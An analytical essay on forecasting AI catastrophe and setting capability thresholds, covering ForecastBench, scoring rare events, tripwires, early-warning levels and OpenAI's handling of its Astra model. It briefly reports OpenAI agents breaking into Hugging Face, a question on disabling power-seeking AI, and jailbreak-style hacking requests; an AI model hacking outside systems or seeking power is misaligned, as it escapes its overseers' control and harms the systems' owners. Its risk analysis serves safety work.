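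The models' short-term and long-term forecasts can be checked against each other before any catastrophe occurs. The chance of 0.01% in the first year leaves 0.46% for the remaining three and a third years to the end of 2030, or about 0.14% a year. These forecasts imply that the annual risk will rise some fourteenfold after September 2027, whereas the expert panel's medians imply a fairly steady 0.06% to 0.09% a year for the whole century. If the models' forecasts are consistent, the 12-month figure on the dashboard should climb towards 0.14% by 2028. If it stays at 0.01% while the figure for 2030 hardly falls, the short-term and long-term forecasts are inconsistent.

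### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

FRI takes the models' forecasts seriously mainly because of their performance on ForecastBench, its test of how well AI systems predict real events. The test has two kinds of question. A program generates "dataset" questions from regularly updated figures such as share prices and economic statistics. "Market" questions come from prediction platforms, where people bet on or estimate the outcome of events. For market questions, the AI systems can see the current market price or crowd estimate.

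A common measure of accuracy is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, averaged over all questions, so lower is better. An 80% forecast scores 0.04 if the event happens (0.2²) and 0.64 if it doesn't (0.8²). *How well can large language models predict the future?*, an earlier update by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, reported a score of 0.101 for the best model, GPT-4.5. That is about what a forecaster would get by giving 68% to the correct outcome every time. Superforecasters did better. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that they still led on market questions in April 2026, by 80.3 to 75.8 on the leaderboard's newer scale, where higher is better.

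In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) announced that several AI systems had probably caught up with superforecasters. The best, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecasters' median on market questions. FRI's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the overall differences between superforecasters and the leading systems were not statistically significant, with p-values of 0.41 for Cassi and about 0.15 for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.41 means that a gap at least this large would arise by chance 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. These results don't establish that the systems are as accurate as superforecasters, and a p-value of 0.15 is compatible with a real lead for the humans.

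Good Judgment, which sells superforecasters' predictions and so has a stake in the answer, objected to FRI's comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human forecasts date from 2024, so FRI has to extrapolate to compare them with today's systems. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and made few updates, although research has found that teams do better. FRI acknowledges that the extrapolation becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026.

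Other features of the test favour one side or the other. AI developers can enter many systems, and the best of many entries will be partly lucky, as superforecasters pointed out in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*. In the humans' favour, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's post noted that it compared a single model with the median of many people. This is an advantage because taking a median improved accuracy considerably in the 2022 tournament, though Cassi's system now combines several models too.

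The most serious doubt is whether the systems forecast at all on market questions or mostly repeat the price. FRI itself had found that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it saw. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026) recalculated the scores of 527 ForecastBench entrants in August. Of those with enough resolved questions, 442 did worse than if they had copied the price. None clearly beat copying after a correction for the number of tests, which is necessary because about 26 of 527 entrants would appear to beat it by luck at the usual 5% level. Cassi's system and the superforecasters' median came closest, so on this measure humans haven't shown that they can beat the market either.

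Outside ForecastBench, the evidence is mixed. The blogger Scott Alexander estimated in July that the best AI systems would score about 31 in a contest where top professionals score 36, and he expected them to match the professionals in about six months (Alexander, in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*). *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of 11 analyses, concludes that nobody has tested the claims of parity rigorously enough to rule out chance or leakage. Leakage happens when a model is asked to predict a past event whose outcome is in its training data or search results. One system in the review had a slightly better Brier score than the superforecasters (0.108 against 0.111), but on questions that already had answers.

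Even real parity on ForecastBench would only weakly support AIRO's numbers. FRI picks AIRO's models for their general capability, but the July announcement was based on different systems, which had research tools that their developers had built for forecasting. ForecastBench also rewards skills that are of little use for forecasting catastrophes. A model can look up how often a share price rises in a month or what bettors think of an election, but an AI catastrophe has no past frequency or well-informed market price to consult. Outcomes on ForecastBench arrive soon enough for developers to correct their systems' mistakes, whereas they would have to wait decades to learn from a forecast for 2050. A score based on everyday events would also barely distinguish a forecaster who says 0.01% from one who says 1%.

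## Why forecasts of rare events are hard to check

Waiting to see what happens is a poor way to check forecasts of an AI catastrophe, because nearly every forecaster, worried or not, expects the next few years to pass without one.

Suppose a catastrophe has the same probability p each year, independently of other years. By the rule of three, we would need about 3,000 years without a catastrophe to show from experience alone, with 95% confidence, that p is below 0.1%. ChatGPT appeared about four years ago. Solving (1 − p)^4 = 0.05 gives p ≈ 53%, so four years without a catastrophe rule out only yearly risks above about 53%, and hardly anyone believed the risk was that high.

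Years without a catastrophe do little to settle whether optimists or pessimists are right. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2030 at 0.01% and AI experts put it at 0.35%. This means the superforecasters gave a 99.99% chance to no catastrophe and the experts gave it 99.65%. If none happens, someone who initially thought the two groups equally likely to be right should now give the superforecasters a 50.1% chance of being right and the experts 49.9%. Even if none happens by 2100, the groups' forecasts for that date would change those chances only to 53% and 47%.

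### Scoring forecasters on many rare events

Researchers can get more evidence by asking about many different unlikely events. To compare forecasters, they can use the Brier score, which is the squared error, or the log score, which is −ln q, where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. Lower scores are better. Under both rules, forecasters expect their best score when they report what they believe.

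| Penalty on one question | Forecaster who says 1% | Forecaster who says 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| Brier, event doesn't happen | 0.0001 | 0.000001 |
| Brier, event happens | 0.980 | 0.998 |
| Log, event doesn't happen | 0.010 | 0.001 |
| Log, event happens | 4.6 | 6.9 |

The gap between two forecasters' total log penalties is the logarithm of the odds by which the outcomes favour one over the other. To reach odds of 20 to 1, the gap has to grow to ln 20, or about 3. If such events really happen 1% of the time, the forecaster who says 1% gains on average

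0.01 × ln(0.01/0.001) + 0.99 × ln(0.99/0.999) = 0.0141 per question

At that rate it takes about 210 independent questions to reach 20 to 1. If 0.1% is right, the average gain is only 0.0067, so it takes about 445 questions.

Luck still matters a lot with 210 questions. If 1% is the right probability for each event, there is a one-in-eight chance that none of them happens. That result would be about seven times as likely if 0.1% were right, so it would be evidence for the wrong forecaster. If exactly one event happens, the forecaster who said 1% gets the better log score, but the one who said 0.1% gets the better Brier score.

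A forecasting tournament can realistically include a few hundred questions. *False Dichotomy Alert* (Tetlock, Lu and Mellers, 2022) describes the US intelligence community tournaments that made superforecasters known, which had more than 400 questions over four years. But the organisers chose events they thought had a 10% to 90% chance of happening, because those distinguish forecasters quickly. The paper concedes that the benefit of its methods should fall towards zero as events become rarer, and that nobody has tested the methods on extreme risks. The number of questions needed also grows in proportion to the rarity of the event. Telling a probability of one in 100,000 from one in a million takes between 210,000 and 445,000 questions.

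In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (AI as Normal Technology, 2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor imagine two forecasters who both know the true probability of every event, but one never gives a forecast below 1%. They calculate that it would take about 100 million questions with the log score, or a trillion with the Brier score, to be 95% sure that the better forecaster gets the better score.

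Their numbers are so large because they assume that the forecasters answer different questions, with true probabilities spread evenly between 0 and 100%. The two forecasters would then differ on only one question in a hundred, and luck on the other 99 would hide the difference. If both answered the same questions, all about extremely unlikely events, about 300 questions on which the event didn't happen would be enough to show that the forecaster who kept saying 1% was too high. Finding 300 independent questions that resemble an AI catastrophe is harder. Someone who judges the risk of coups and market crashes well may be no better than others at judging whether people could lose control of an AI system.

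### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A risk calculation gives the probability of a disaster on the assumption that the calculation is right. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that for very small probabilities, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the answer. The total probability is

P(event) = P(event | argument sound) × P(sound) + P(event | argument unsound) × P(unsound)

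Suppose that a safety report puts a risk at one in a million, that there is a 0.1% chance that its argument is unsound, and that the risk would be 1% in that case. The total is

0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011

or 11 in a million. Ten of the 11 come from the possible mistake, so a more careful version of the same calculation would hardly lower the total.

A 0.1% chance of a serious flaw is probably optimistic. Ord and his co-authors cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if they all received the scrutiny that the best ones do. They also describe a safety study for a particle collider at Brookhaven, which put the chance of creating a form of matter that would consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would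 be 0.3%, more than a million times the estimated risk. Two researchers found a gap in the argument after the collider had been running for five years.

A mistake could also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate, but Ord and colleagues reply that when an estimate is already close to zero, almost any other value is higher. Allowing for mistakes can lower a larger estimate. If forecasters have a 10% chance of reasoning badly, and the risk is 1% when they do, a forecast of 0.01% rises elevenfold to 0.11%, while a forecast of 12% falls to 10.9%. The argument is therefore more of a problem for people who are very confident that AI is safe. However, a forecaster who says 0.01% may already have allowed for being wrong, and correcting the figure again would count the same doubt twice.

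A second, independent argument makes a risk estimate much more reliable. If two independent arguments each have a 0.1% chance of being unsound, the chance that both are unsound is one in a million. Physicists gave two arguments that the Large Hadron Collider at CERN was safe. They argued that any tiny black holes it made would evaporate, and that even if they didn't, the survival of very dense stars shows that such black holes can't be dangerous. Estimates of AI risk rarely have this kind of independent support, because the same people and arguments appear in several of them.

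### How much harm, as well as whether

Most forecasting questions, such as whether an event will kill at least 50 people, have a yes or no answer. Taleb and Tetlock (2013), in *On the Difference between Binary Prediction and True Exposure*, point out that most real exposures depend on how large the event is, so they are much more sensitive to rare extremes than yes-or-no questions are.

Two forecasters might agree on the chance that an AI-driven event will kill at least 50 people but disagree on how deadly it could be. Both think such events usually kill about 50, but the first believes 1 in 100 would kill a million, while the second believes 1 in 10,000 would. The first therefore expects an average of about 10,000 deaths per event, and the second about 150. They will always get the same score on the yes/no question, even though the first expects 67 times as much harm.

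Terrorism provides real data on this kind of distribution. Clauset and Woodard (2012), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, analysed 13,274 deadly attacks between 1968 and 2007. The sizes of attacks that killed at least ten people fit a power law, in which the frequency of attacks falls steadily as their size is multiplied:

share of these attacks that kill at least x people = (x/10)^−1.4

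On this curve, only one attack in 630 kills 1,000 people or more, but those attacks account for (1,000/10)^−0.4, or 16%, of all deaths. Clauset and Woodard give the curve's exponent an uncertainty of ±0.1, and even that small an error could put the share anywhere from 10% to 25%.

Clauset and Woodard used the smaller attacks to examine whether the attacks of 11 September 2001, which killed nearly 3,000 people, were a freak event. They removed the 11 September attacks from the data, resampled the rest many times, fitted a curve to the large attacks in each sample and calculated the chance of at least one attack of that size. The estimated chance was between 11% and 35% over the 40 years. They couldn't tell from the data whether a power law or one of two alternative curves was correct, so they reported the results separately instead of averaging them.

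*Rejoinder* (2014), a reply to comments on the paper, suggests that the frequency of much smaller events may give accurate estimates for large ones. If this worked for AI, we could estimate the risk of a catastrophe without waiting for one to happen. The blogger titotal doubts that it would, arguing in *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain* that AI has caused too few deaths to fit a trend, and that the result would describe current systems instead of the future ones people worry about. Losses from cyberattacks are numerous enough for a similar analysis, but most of them come from attacks by people, and losses caused by AI agents may not follow the same relationship between size and frequency.

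A simpler improvement is to ask forecasters to give a probability for each of a range of possible death tolls. Tetlock and colleagues recommend this for extreme risks, along with the log score, which heavily penalises anyone who gives almost no chance to something that then happens.

### Records that only survivors can read

Towns keep records of past floods, but nobody would be left to record human extinction, so everyone who looks back sees a history in which humanity survived, however high the risk was.

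In the Brookhaven argument, physicists reasoned that cosmic rays have been causing similar collisions for billions of years without destroying the Earth, the Moon or the visible stars. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom noticed a gap in this reasoning, since observers would see much the same thing in a dangerous universe. If 990 of every 1,000 planets had been destroyed, people on the other ten would still find their own planet intact. Tegmark and Bostrom got around this problem by using a model of when planets form. If such disasters were common, most observers should live on planets that formed early, but the Earth formed fairly late. They put the risk from colliders at less than one in a trillion per year, although Ord and colleagues note that this estimate depends on a complex model and could be wrong.

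For AI, survivorship bias matters less than the shortage of data, because there are only a few years of relevant history for it to distort. It also affects evidence about smaller disasters much less than evidence about extinction. If an event killed a tenth of humanity, the survivors could record it, and people normally survive near misses.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

A good warning can look wrong because people acted on it. If forecasters put the risk of a major attack at 10%, and a government responds with defences that reduce it to 1%, there will probably be no attack. The forecasters will then score worse than someone who said 1% from the start, even though their warning was correct and useful. A reassuring forecast can raise the risk by persuading people to drop a safeguard.

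Forecasters can instead give two probabilities, one with a policy and one without it. But Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) explain in *Reciprocal Scoring* that simply asking what will happen if a policy is or isn't adopted doesn't isolate its effect. In early 2020, a forecaster who believed that masks save lives might still have predicted more COVID-19 deaths if the US government required them than if it didn't, because a government is more likely to require masks when an outbreak is severe. Karger and his colleagues therefore tell forecasters to assume that the policy starts immediately and everything else stays the same. The difference between the two answers then estimates the policy's effect, but no one can check it directly because only one of the two scenarios will happen.

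With AI, it is hard even to describe the world without the policy. A reader commenting on Narayanan and Kapoor's essay pointed out that companies try to make their systems controllable as part of making a good product, so there is no clear example of AI development without safety work. When Saeri and his co-authors asked experts to assume no new AI-specific safeguards, the experts may have imagined very different worlds.

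### The case against using these probabilities

Narayanan and Kapoor object to governments using probabilities of AI extinction to justify policy, but not to giving probabilities to unique events. They see three ways to defend a probability to a skeptic, and argue that none works for AI extinction.

A forecaster could justify an estimate with similar past cases, as a car insurer does. Proposed comparisons for AI include animal extinctions and the Industrial Revolution, but these provide almost no evidence about whether people will build a superintelligent system or lose control of it. A forecaster could also use a trusted theory. Scientists can estimate how often large asteroid impacts occur because they have seen thousands of small ones and understand the physics. There is no comparable theory of how companies, governments and future AI systems will behave. A good track record could also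 support an estimate, but a record based on ordinary events is poor evidence of skill at forecasting extreme ones.

The probability estimates are then guesses, and Narayanan and Kapoor argue that a guess can't justify restrictions on people who could reasonably reject it. For example, a ban on openly releasing powerful models would burden the people and companies that use them, and a government that relied on a survey figure of 1% or 10% couldn't explain to them where the number came from. This argument is stronger than the complaint that forecasts are uncertain, because it would still apply if the guess turned out to be right.

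Other evidence supports their doubts about very small probabilities. *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*, a post from the Forecasting Research Institute, reports that people usually treat a tiny probability as zero but give it too much weight when asked to think about it. Asking people to forecast a rare event can therefore change the probability they give it.

Narayanan and Kapoor are less convincing when they argue that scoring rules encourage forecasters to exaggerate. A forecaster who thinks 0.01% and 1% are equally likely to be right gets the best expected score by reporting the average, about 0.5%. The average is also the right figure for calculating expected harm, so the scoring rule rewards the answer a decision-maker needs, even though it looks high because it is half the higher estimate and about 50 times the lower one. Their argument that people who worry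 about AI are more likely to become AI forecasters is better, although it doesn't show how large the bias is.

### Decisions without a reliable number

The most common reply is that a government can't avoid relying on a probability, because even doing nothing makes sense only if the risk is low enough. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle Challenger, whose engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on when they warned against its 1986 launch. The paper argues that when people have to make a decision, they must work with rough and contested probabilities. Tetlock and colleagues add that anyone who rejects such probabilities entirely has no way to dismiss far-fetched fears and would have to let any frightening story stop a new technology.

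A simple calculation shows how a decision implies a probability. Imagine a safeguard that would halve the risk of a catastrophe costing $10 trillion. If the safeguard costs $1 billion a year, it pays for itself on average when the yearly risk is above

$1 billion / (0.5 × $10 trillion) = 0.02%

A government that rejects the safeguard because of its cost is acting as if the risk were lower than that. This point answers only part of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, because it doesn't show that a survey figure is a better guide than the officials' own judgement.

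Some decisions can be made with only a range of estimates. If credible estimates in this invented example ran from 0.001% to 0.1% a year, a $10 million safeguard would be worth buying at every value in the range, and a $10 billion one at none of them. The disagreement would matter only for safeguards priced in between. Narayanan and Kapoor also want policies that suit a range of estimates, but they insist that the policies should help even if the risk is negligible. A reader commenting on their essay asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. The reader added that if forecasts are so unreliable, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their own claim that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk.

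A comparison between estimates can be more reliable than the estimates themselves. If the expert panel's forecasts for 2050 were all ten times too high, the fivefold difference between its forecasts for rapid and slow AI progress would still be right. But some errors don't cancel out. In Righetti's epidemic model, for example, a mistake about how willing biologists are to attack would not.

Some evidence also suggests that small probabilities carry information. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist quoted by the US Holocaust Memorial Museum, found that forecasters gained most from precise numbers when they described very small probabilities. He gave the difference between 5% and 2% as an example that matters for policy. It is much less clear whether the same holds for the difference between 0.1% and 0.01%.

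More recently, *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposed that instead of a single probability, experts report the strength of the evidence for a catastrophe, the strength of the evidence against it, and the share that is unknown. In Lohn's example, you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. The evidence for rolling a star is 1/6, the evidence against is 2/6, and the remaining 3/6 is unknown. Someone asked for a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

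A forecast of 25% could mean 25% for the event, 75% against and no ignorance, or 0.1% for, 0.3% against and 99.6% ignorance. A government might respond to the first with safeguards and to the second with research. Unlike a single number, Lohn's method distinguishes the two. It doesn't make the experts' forecasts any easier to check, because no outcome would show that 99.6% was the correct amount of ignorance.

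### Scoring forecasters against one another

The 2022 tournament used reciprocal scoring for questions that would take too long to resolve. In the usual version, organisers divide forecasters into two groups and reward each person for predicting the other group's median. If everyone expects the others to work hard and be honest, each person's best strategy is to look for the true answer.

Karger and colleagues tested the idea on questions whose answers arrived within weeks, such as COVID-19 cases, oil prices and the weather. They randomly assigned 1,284 people to three groups. One group could win prizes for accuracy, another could win them for matching a panel of superforecasters, and the control group's prizes didn't depend on its answers. Each person gave a median forecast and four other points on the range of possible outcomes.

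| Typical error compared with the control group's average (lower is better) | Median forecast | All five points |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded for accuracy | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Rewarded for matching superforecasters | −0.52 | −0.51 |
| Control | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For the median forecast, trying to match superforecasters worked as well as aiming for accuracy. It worked slightly worse when the score included all five points of the forecast, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.03). This is a mild warning about using the method on extreme risks, because the five points include the high and low ends of the range. Even those ends were 5% and 95%, far from the probabilities in a forecast of extinction.

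Reciprocal scoring can also reward agreement on a wrong answer. Karger and his co-authors describe three forecasters who must predict deaths from pandemics over the next century and win a prize only if they agree. They would win whether they all said zero, all quoted the first number they found online, or all did serious research. The designers' solution depends on at least one person being known to work hard, and on hard work leading to the truth. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that more research would bring forecasters closer to the truth about AI extinction. They also point out that the medians from the 2022 tournament are now public, so future participants can copy them. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock defend the approach but accept that its gains may be modest and limited to the next one to five years.

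### Conditional questions and precursors

Another approach breaks a distant question into nearer ones. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of extinction by 2100 at 1%. She also gives a 10% chance to some warning sign by 2030, and says that she would raise her estimate to 5% if it appeared. To be consistent, she must lower it to about 0.56% if it doesn't, because

0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 0.56% ≈ 1%

By 2030, everyone will know whether the sign appeared and whether the forecaster changed her mind as promised. Over many such questions, they can also check whether her 10% forecasts come true about one time in ten, but they still can't check the 5% estimate.

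In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for the most useful warning signs. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters, turned the answers into 75 questions, and asked eight superforecasters how each outcome would change their estimate of the probability of extinction. They then calculated each question's value of information, which is high if the answer is reasonably uncertain and would change the estimate a lot. Among questions that resolve by 2030, the study's questions were on average nine times as informative as the most popular AI questions on two forecasting websites.

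Even so, the best question, about AI causing large-scale deaths, had only 6.3% of the highest possible value, compared with 0.28% for the best question from the websites. These figures are rough because they come from only eight forecasters. They also depend on the forecasters' predictions of how they would change their own minds, which nobody can check until the first answers arrive.

One forecasting question is whether, by 2050, developers will have to spend more than $5 million to disable an AI after it shows power-seeking behaviour, which can include hacking. OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face in July 2026, but whether that would count depends partly on how much it cost to stop them. So an event can come very close to the warning sign in a question and still leave the question unresolved.

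Precursors like these are much easier to score because they are more common. If one forecaster says 10% and another says 1%, it takes only about 20 to 40 questions to favor one over the other by 20 to 1. Tetlock and colleagues recommend linking such forecasts to larger risks, for example by treating small naval clashes as early warnings of a major war. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept forecasts of AI's measured abilities and economic effects, since forecasters can build a track record on them. The weakness is that the link between the precursor and the catastrophe may change once people see the warning. If a break-in by AI agents leads every developer to secure its test environments, the next break-in becomes less likely, and the old estimate of what usually follows a break-in no longer applies.

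## Setting thresholds that trigger action

A developer with a finished model has to decide within weeks whether to release it, even though people can argue for decades about the odds of a catastrophe. Many developers try to settle part of that decision beforehand by making what *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky, 2024) calls if-then commitments. The developer promises that if a model has a certain ability, it will delay the model until certain safeguards are in place.

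A usable commitment has five parts. Suppose a developer worries about models that can break into well-protected systems. It needs a threshold, the level of hacking ability it considers too dangerous without extra safeguards. It also needs a test of that ability, an early-warning level below the threshold, and a retest interval, because models improve between tests. Finally, it needs a response it has committed to, such as cutting the model off from the internet.

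### Choosing the tripwires

Karnofsky calls the ability that triggers a response a tripwire, and he proposes six:

- guiding a non-expert through making a chemical or biological weapon
- helping a mid-level state programme develop far worse ones
- making professional persuasion much cheaper
- raising a mid-level state's hacking to the standard of the best intelligence services
- greatly speeding up the discovery of software flaws
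- automating or greatly accelerating AI research

He looked for threats with a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion of damage, or a smaller but real chance of causing more than $100 billion. He also limited the list to dangers whose safeguards take a long time to prepare. A developer can add a quick, cheap safeguard as soon as the danger looks plausible.

Each tripwire should come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run in practice. For basic weapons, this might test whether a model can guide an amateur through a harmless task as difficult as making the weapon. Hong's laboratory trial came fairly close to this, but such trials are slow and expensive, so developers also need cheap tests of skills that the limit eval requires. A model that fails a cheap test would probably fail the limit eval too, but passing is only weak evidence of real danger.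 If a model does well on the limit eval, no harder practical test remains, and Karnofsky thinks the developer should act as if the model may well have the dangerous ability.

He offered the list as a sketch based only on informal damage estimates, and thought the case for the two hacking tripwires was probably weaker than the case for some of the others. Less than two years later, hacking became the first area in which OpenAI placed a model at its highest danger level.

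### Ability or risk

All six tripwires are capability thresholds, because they describe what a model can do. A risk threshold instead limits the probability and severity of harm. For example, it might allow a model to add no more than 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of an engineered epidemic.

Other industries often use risk thresholds. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) gives the example of American aviation, where a failure that prevents a safe landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. British nuclear regulators consider a risk of death to a member of the public unacceptable above one in 10,000 a year and broadly acceptable below one in a million. Between those levels, operators must keep reducing the risk until the cost of reducing it further is grossly out of proportion to the benefit.

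Risk thresholds are useful because they concern the harm itself and use the same units for every danger. A company can therefore see whether it is spending heavily on one danger and neglecting another just as large. Setting the limit in advance also makes it harder for a company to decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable.

Estimates of AI risk are unreliable, and a company that must stay below a risk limit has a reason to produce low ones. There is also little agreement on how much risk is acceptable. For accidents that kill 1,000 people, Koessler and colleagues cite limits that differ by a factor of 100,000 between industries and countries.

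They therefore recommend a compromise. A developer sets a risk threshold, then uses a risk model to find the level of capability at which AI would exceed it. The developer uses that level as the capability threshold and relies mainly on it when making decisions.

Righetti's epidemic model, published later, can be used to try this. With Righetti's central estimates, each extra percentage point of laboratory success among science graduates adds about 0.03 percentage points to the annual chance of an epidemic. Suppose the limit on that increase is 0.1 percentage points, an invented figure. If nothing else changes, AI would reach the limit by raising graduates' success rate from 1% to about 4%, so the capability threshold is a success rate of about 4%.

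However, the top of Righetti's range for how many graduates would attempt an attack is 100 times the bottom. The threshold is a success rate of 1.3% at the top of the range and 33% at the bottom. Even the central threshold would be hard to test. Detecting a rise from 1% to 4% takes about 580 people in each group, by the formula that Vaccaro and colleagues propose for safety trials, and Hong's trial had about 77.

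Newer risk models therefore make the advice easier to follow, but they don't justify basing decisions directly on risk estimates. SaferAI also reports its results mainly as multiples of the baseline, whereas Koessler and colleagues want limits on the absolute increase. As they point out, a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Developers still find risk thresholds hard to apply reliably, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026). The Forum is an industry body whose members may prefer thresholds that leave them more discretion, but its technical point is correct.

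### Where to put the early warning

If an ability doubles every four months and the developer tests every six months, the ability grows between tests by a factor of

2^(6/4) ≈ 2.8

A model just under the early-warning level at one test could therefore produce a successor 2.8 times as capable by the next. To get a warning before any model crosses the threshold, the developer has to put the early-warning level at about a third of it (1/2.8, or 35%). If safeguards take time to build, the level has to be lower still:

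early-warning level = threshold / 2^((retest interval + preparation time) / doubling time)

| Doubling time | Test every 3 months | Test every 6 months | Test every 6 months, with 3 months to prepare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 50% of the threshold | 25% | 13% |
| 4 months | 59% | 35% | 21% |
| 7 months | 74% | 55% | 41% |

The calculation needs a measure that can double, such as a time horizon. A model that scores 60% on a benchmark can't double its score, and a rise from 60% to 90% may represent any amount of progress.

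The early-warning level needs an extra margin for measurement error. Suppose the threshold is a time horizon of 40 hours, which puts the early-warning level at 14 hours. METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 would not trigger the warning, but its confidence interval reaches 66 hours, so the model could already be over the threshold.

Google DeepMind's early-warning levels, which it calls "alert thresholds", are meant to flag a model that might reach one of the company's critical levels before the next round of tests. The best comparison of retest intervals is *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), which scored the published policies of 12 companies. Microsoft promised to retest at least every six months, and the South Korean company Naver every three months or after a sixfold rise in performance. Only Anthropic tied its tests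 both to fixed periods and to increases in computing power. Seven of the 12 scored 10% or less on this point because they didn't commit to a regular schedule, and without one nobody can work out how early their warnings would come.

### How often the alarm is wrong

A low early-warning level catches more dangerous models but also causes more false alarms. Suppose that 5% of the models a developer tests are truly over the line. The test catches 90% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are over the line and the test flags 45 of these, along with 95 of the 950 that are safe. The chance that a flagged model is really over the line is

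45 / (45 + 95) = 32%

Only about a third of the alarms are correct, even though the test classifies 90% of models correctly. A pass is much more informative, because only five of the 860 models that pass (0.6%) are over the threshold.

The share of alarms that are correct depends on how common dangerous models are, which nobody knows. If 30% of models were over the threshold instead of 5%, 79% of alarms would be correct. The same alarm therefore deserves more weight as models approach the threshold.

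A second test helps if it makes different mistakes from the first. With the same error rates, it would flag about 40 of the 45 dangerous models again but only about ten of the 95 safe ones, so 81% of the remaining alarms would be right. But if both tests contain questions that leaked into the training data, the second will mostly repeat the first one's errors.

Acting on an alarm that is probably false can make sense. If the alarm has a 32% chance of being right, a precaution is worth taking on average when the harm it would prevent from a dangerous model is more than about three times the loss it causes.

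The same reasoning can help a developer decide how sensitive to make the test. Suppose a lower pass mark would catch 99% of dangerous models but flag 30% of safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, the developer would catch 4.5 more dangerous ones and have 190 more false alarms, or about 42 for each extra dangerous model caught. The lower mark is worthwhile if missing a dangerous model is more than 42 times as bad as a false alarm. It could easily be that much worse for a model that might help somebody start an epidemic, but probably not for one that makes ordinary fraud slightly easier.

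False alarms delay useful products, and if they are frequent, staff may stop taking alarms seriously. Developers can reduce this harm by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. Koessler and colleagues suggest that crossing a lower threshold might only require a company to tell its board or a regulator, or to run deeper tests.

### OpenAI's decision on Astra

In August 2026 OpenAI took precautions before it had a firm result. Its policy on dangerous abilities, the Preparedness Framework, has two main levels, High and Critical. A model is Critical in hacking if it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a broad goal.

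OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, says Astra's preliminary test results were so strong that OpenAI "cannot rule out" the Critical level. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security rules and began monitoring everything the model did as an agent, including in training and tests. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives the preliminary results and the Hugging Face break-in as reasons for strengthening safeguards throughout training.

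OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reported the firm finding 25 days after the first announcement. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. Because the answers might have been in Astra's training data, OpenAI built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. During that test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In expert-led assessments, it also broke out of a well-protected browser and gained full control of a well-protected operating system.

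The examples OpenAI describes are impressive, but they cover only a few systems, and the threshold refers to "many". OpenAI had to judge whether Astra could do the same on other systems, and it chose the more cautious answer. A company under more commercial pressure could have used the same wording to reach the opposite conclusion.

OpenAI first treated a model as High in hacking in February, about seven months before it judged Astra to be Critical. A developer that tested every six months would have had one scheduled test in that time.

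Reaching the Critical level changed the conditions of Astra's release but didn't prevent it. OpenAI had already paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face break-in, and it kept a large training run on hold until 28 August. It then judged that its safeguards reduced the risk enough and released the model on 3 September, but only a small group of testers could use the model's most advanced hacking abilities.

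The model's own refusals are one of those safeguards. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of requests meant to trick it into helping with hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The announcement gives no minimum that Astra had to reach, so readers can't tell whether 80% would also have been enough. OpenAI's filters and monitoring may stop some of the requests that the model doesn't refuse.

Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may mistakenly stop legitimate tasks, including long ones unrelated to security. Because most users are honest, false alarms are an even bigger problem here than in tests of models. If one request in 10,000 were malicious and a filter had the same error rates as the test above, only about one flag in 1,100 would be correct (these figures are again invented). A usable filter therefore needs a false-alarm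 rate far below 10%. Filters will also block some defenders who are trying to fix the flaws that attackers exploit.

### Tiers and forecasts in the European code

Developers of general-purpose AI models can sign the European Union's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must define measurable tiers for each large-scale risk, based mainly on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. Some developers already use such tiers. Anthropic, for example, found that Claude Opus 5.5 had reached the company's first tier for chemical and biological weapons but not its second.

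The Code also requires signatories to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they have to explain their assumptions. A simple estimate extends the current trend:

time to the next tier = doubling time × log₂(tier / current level)

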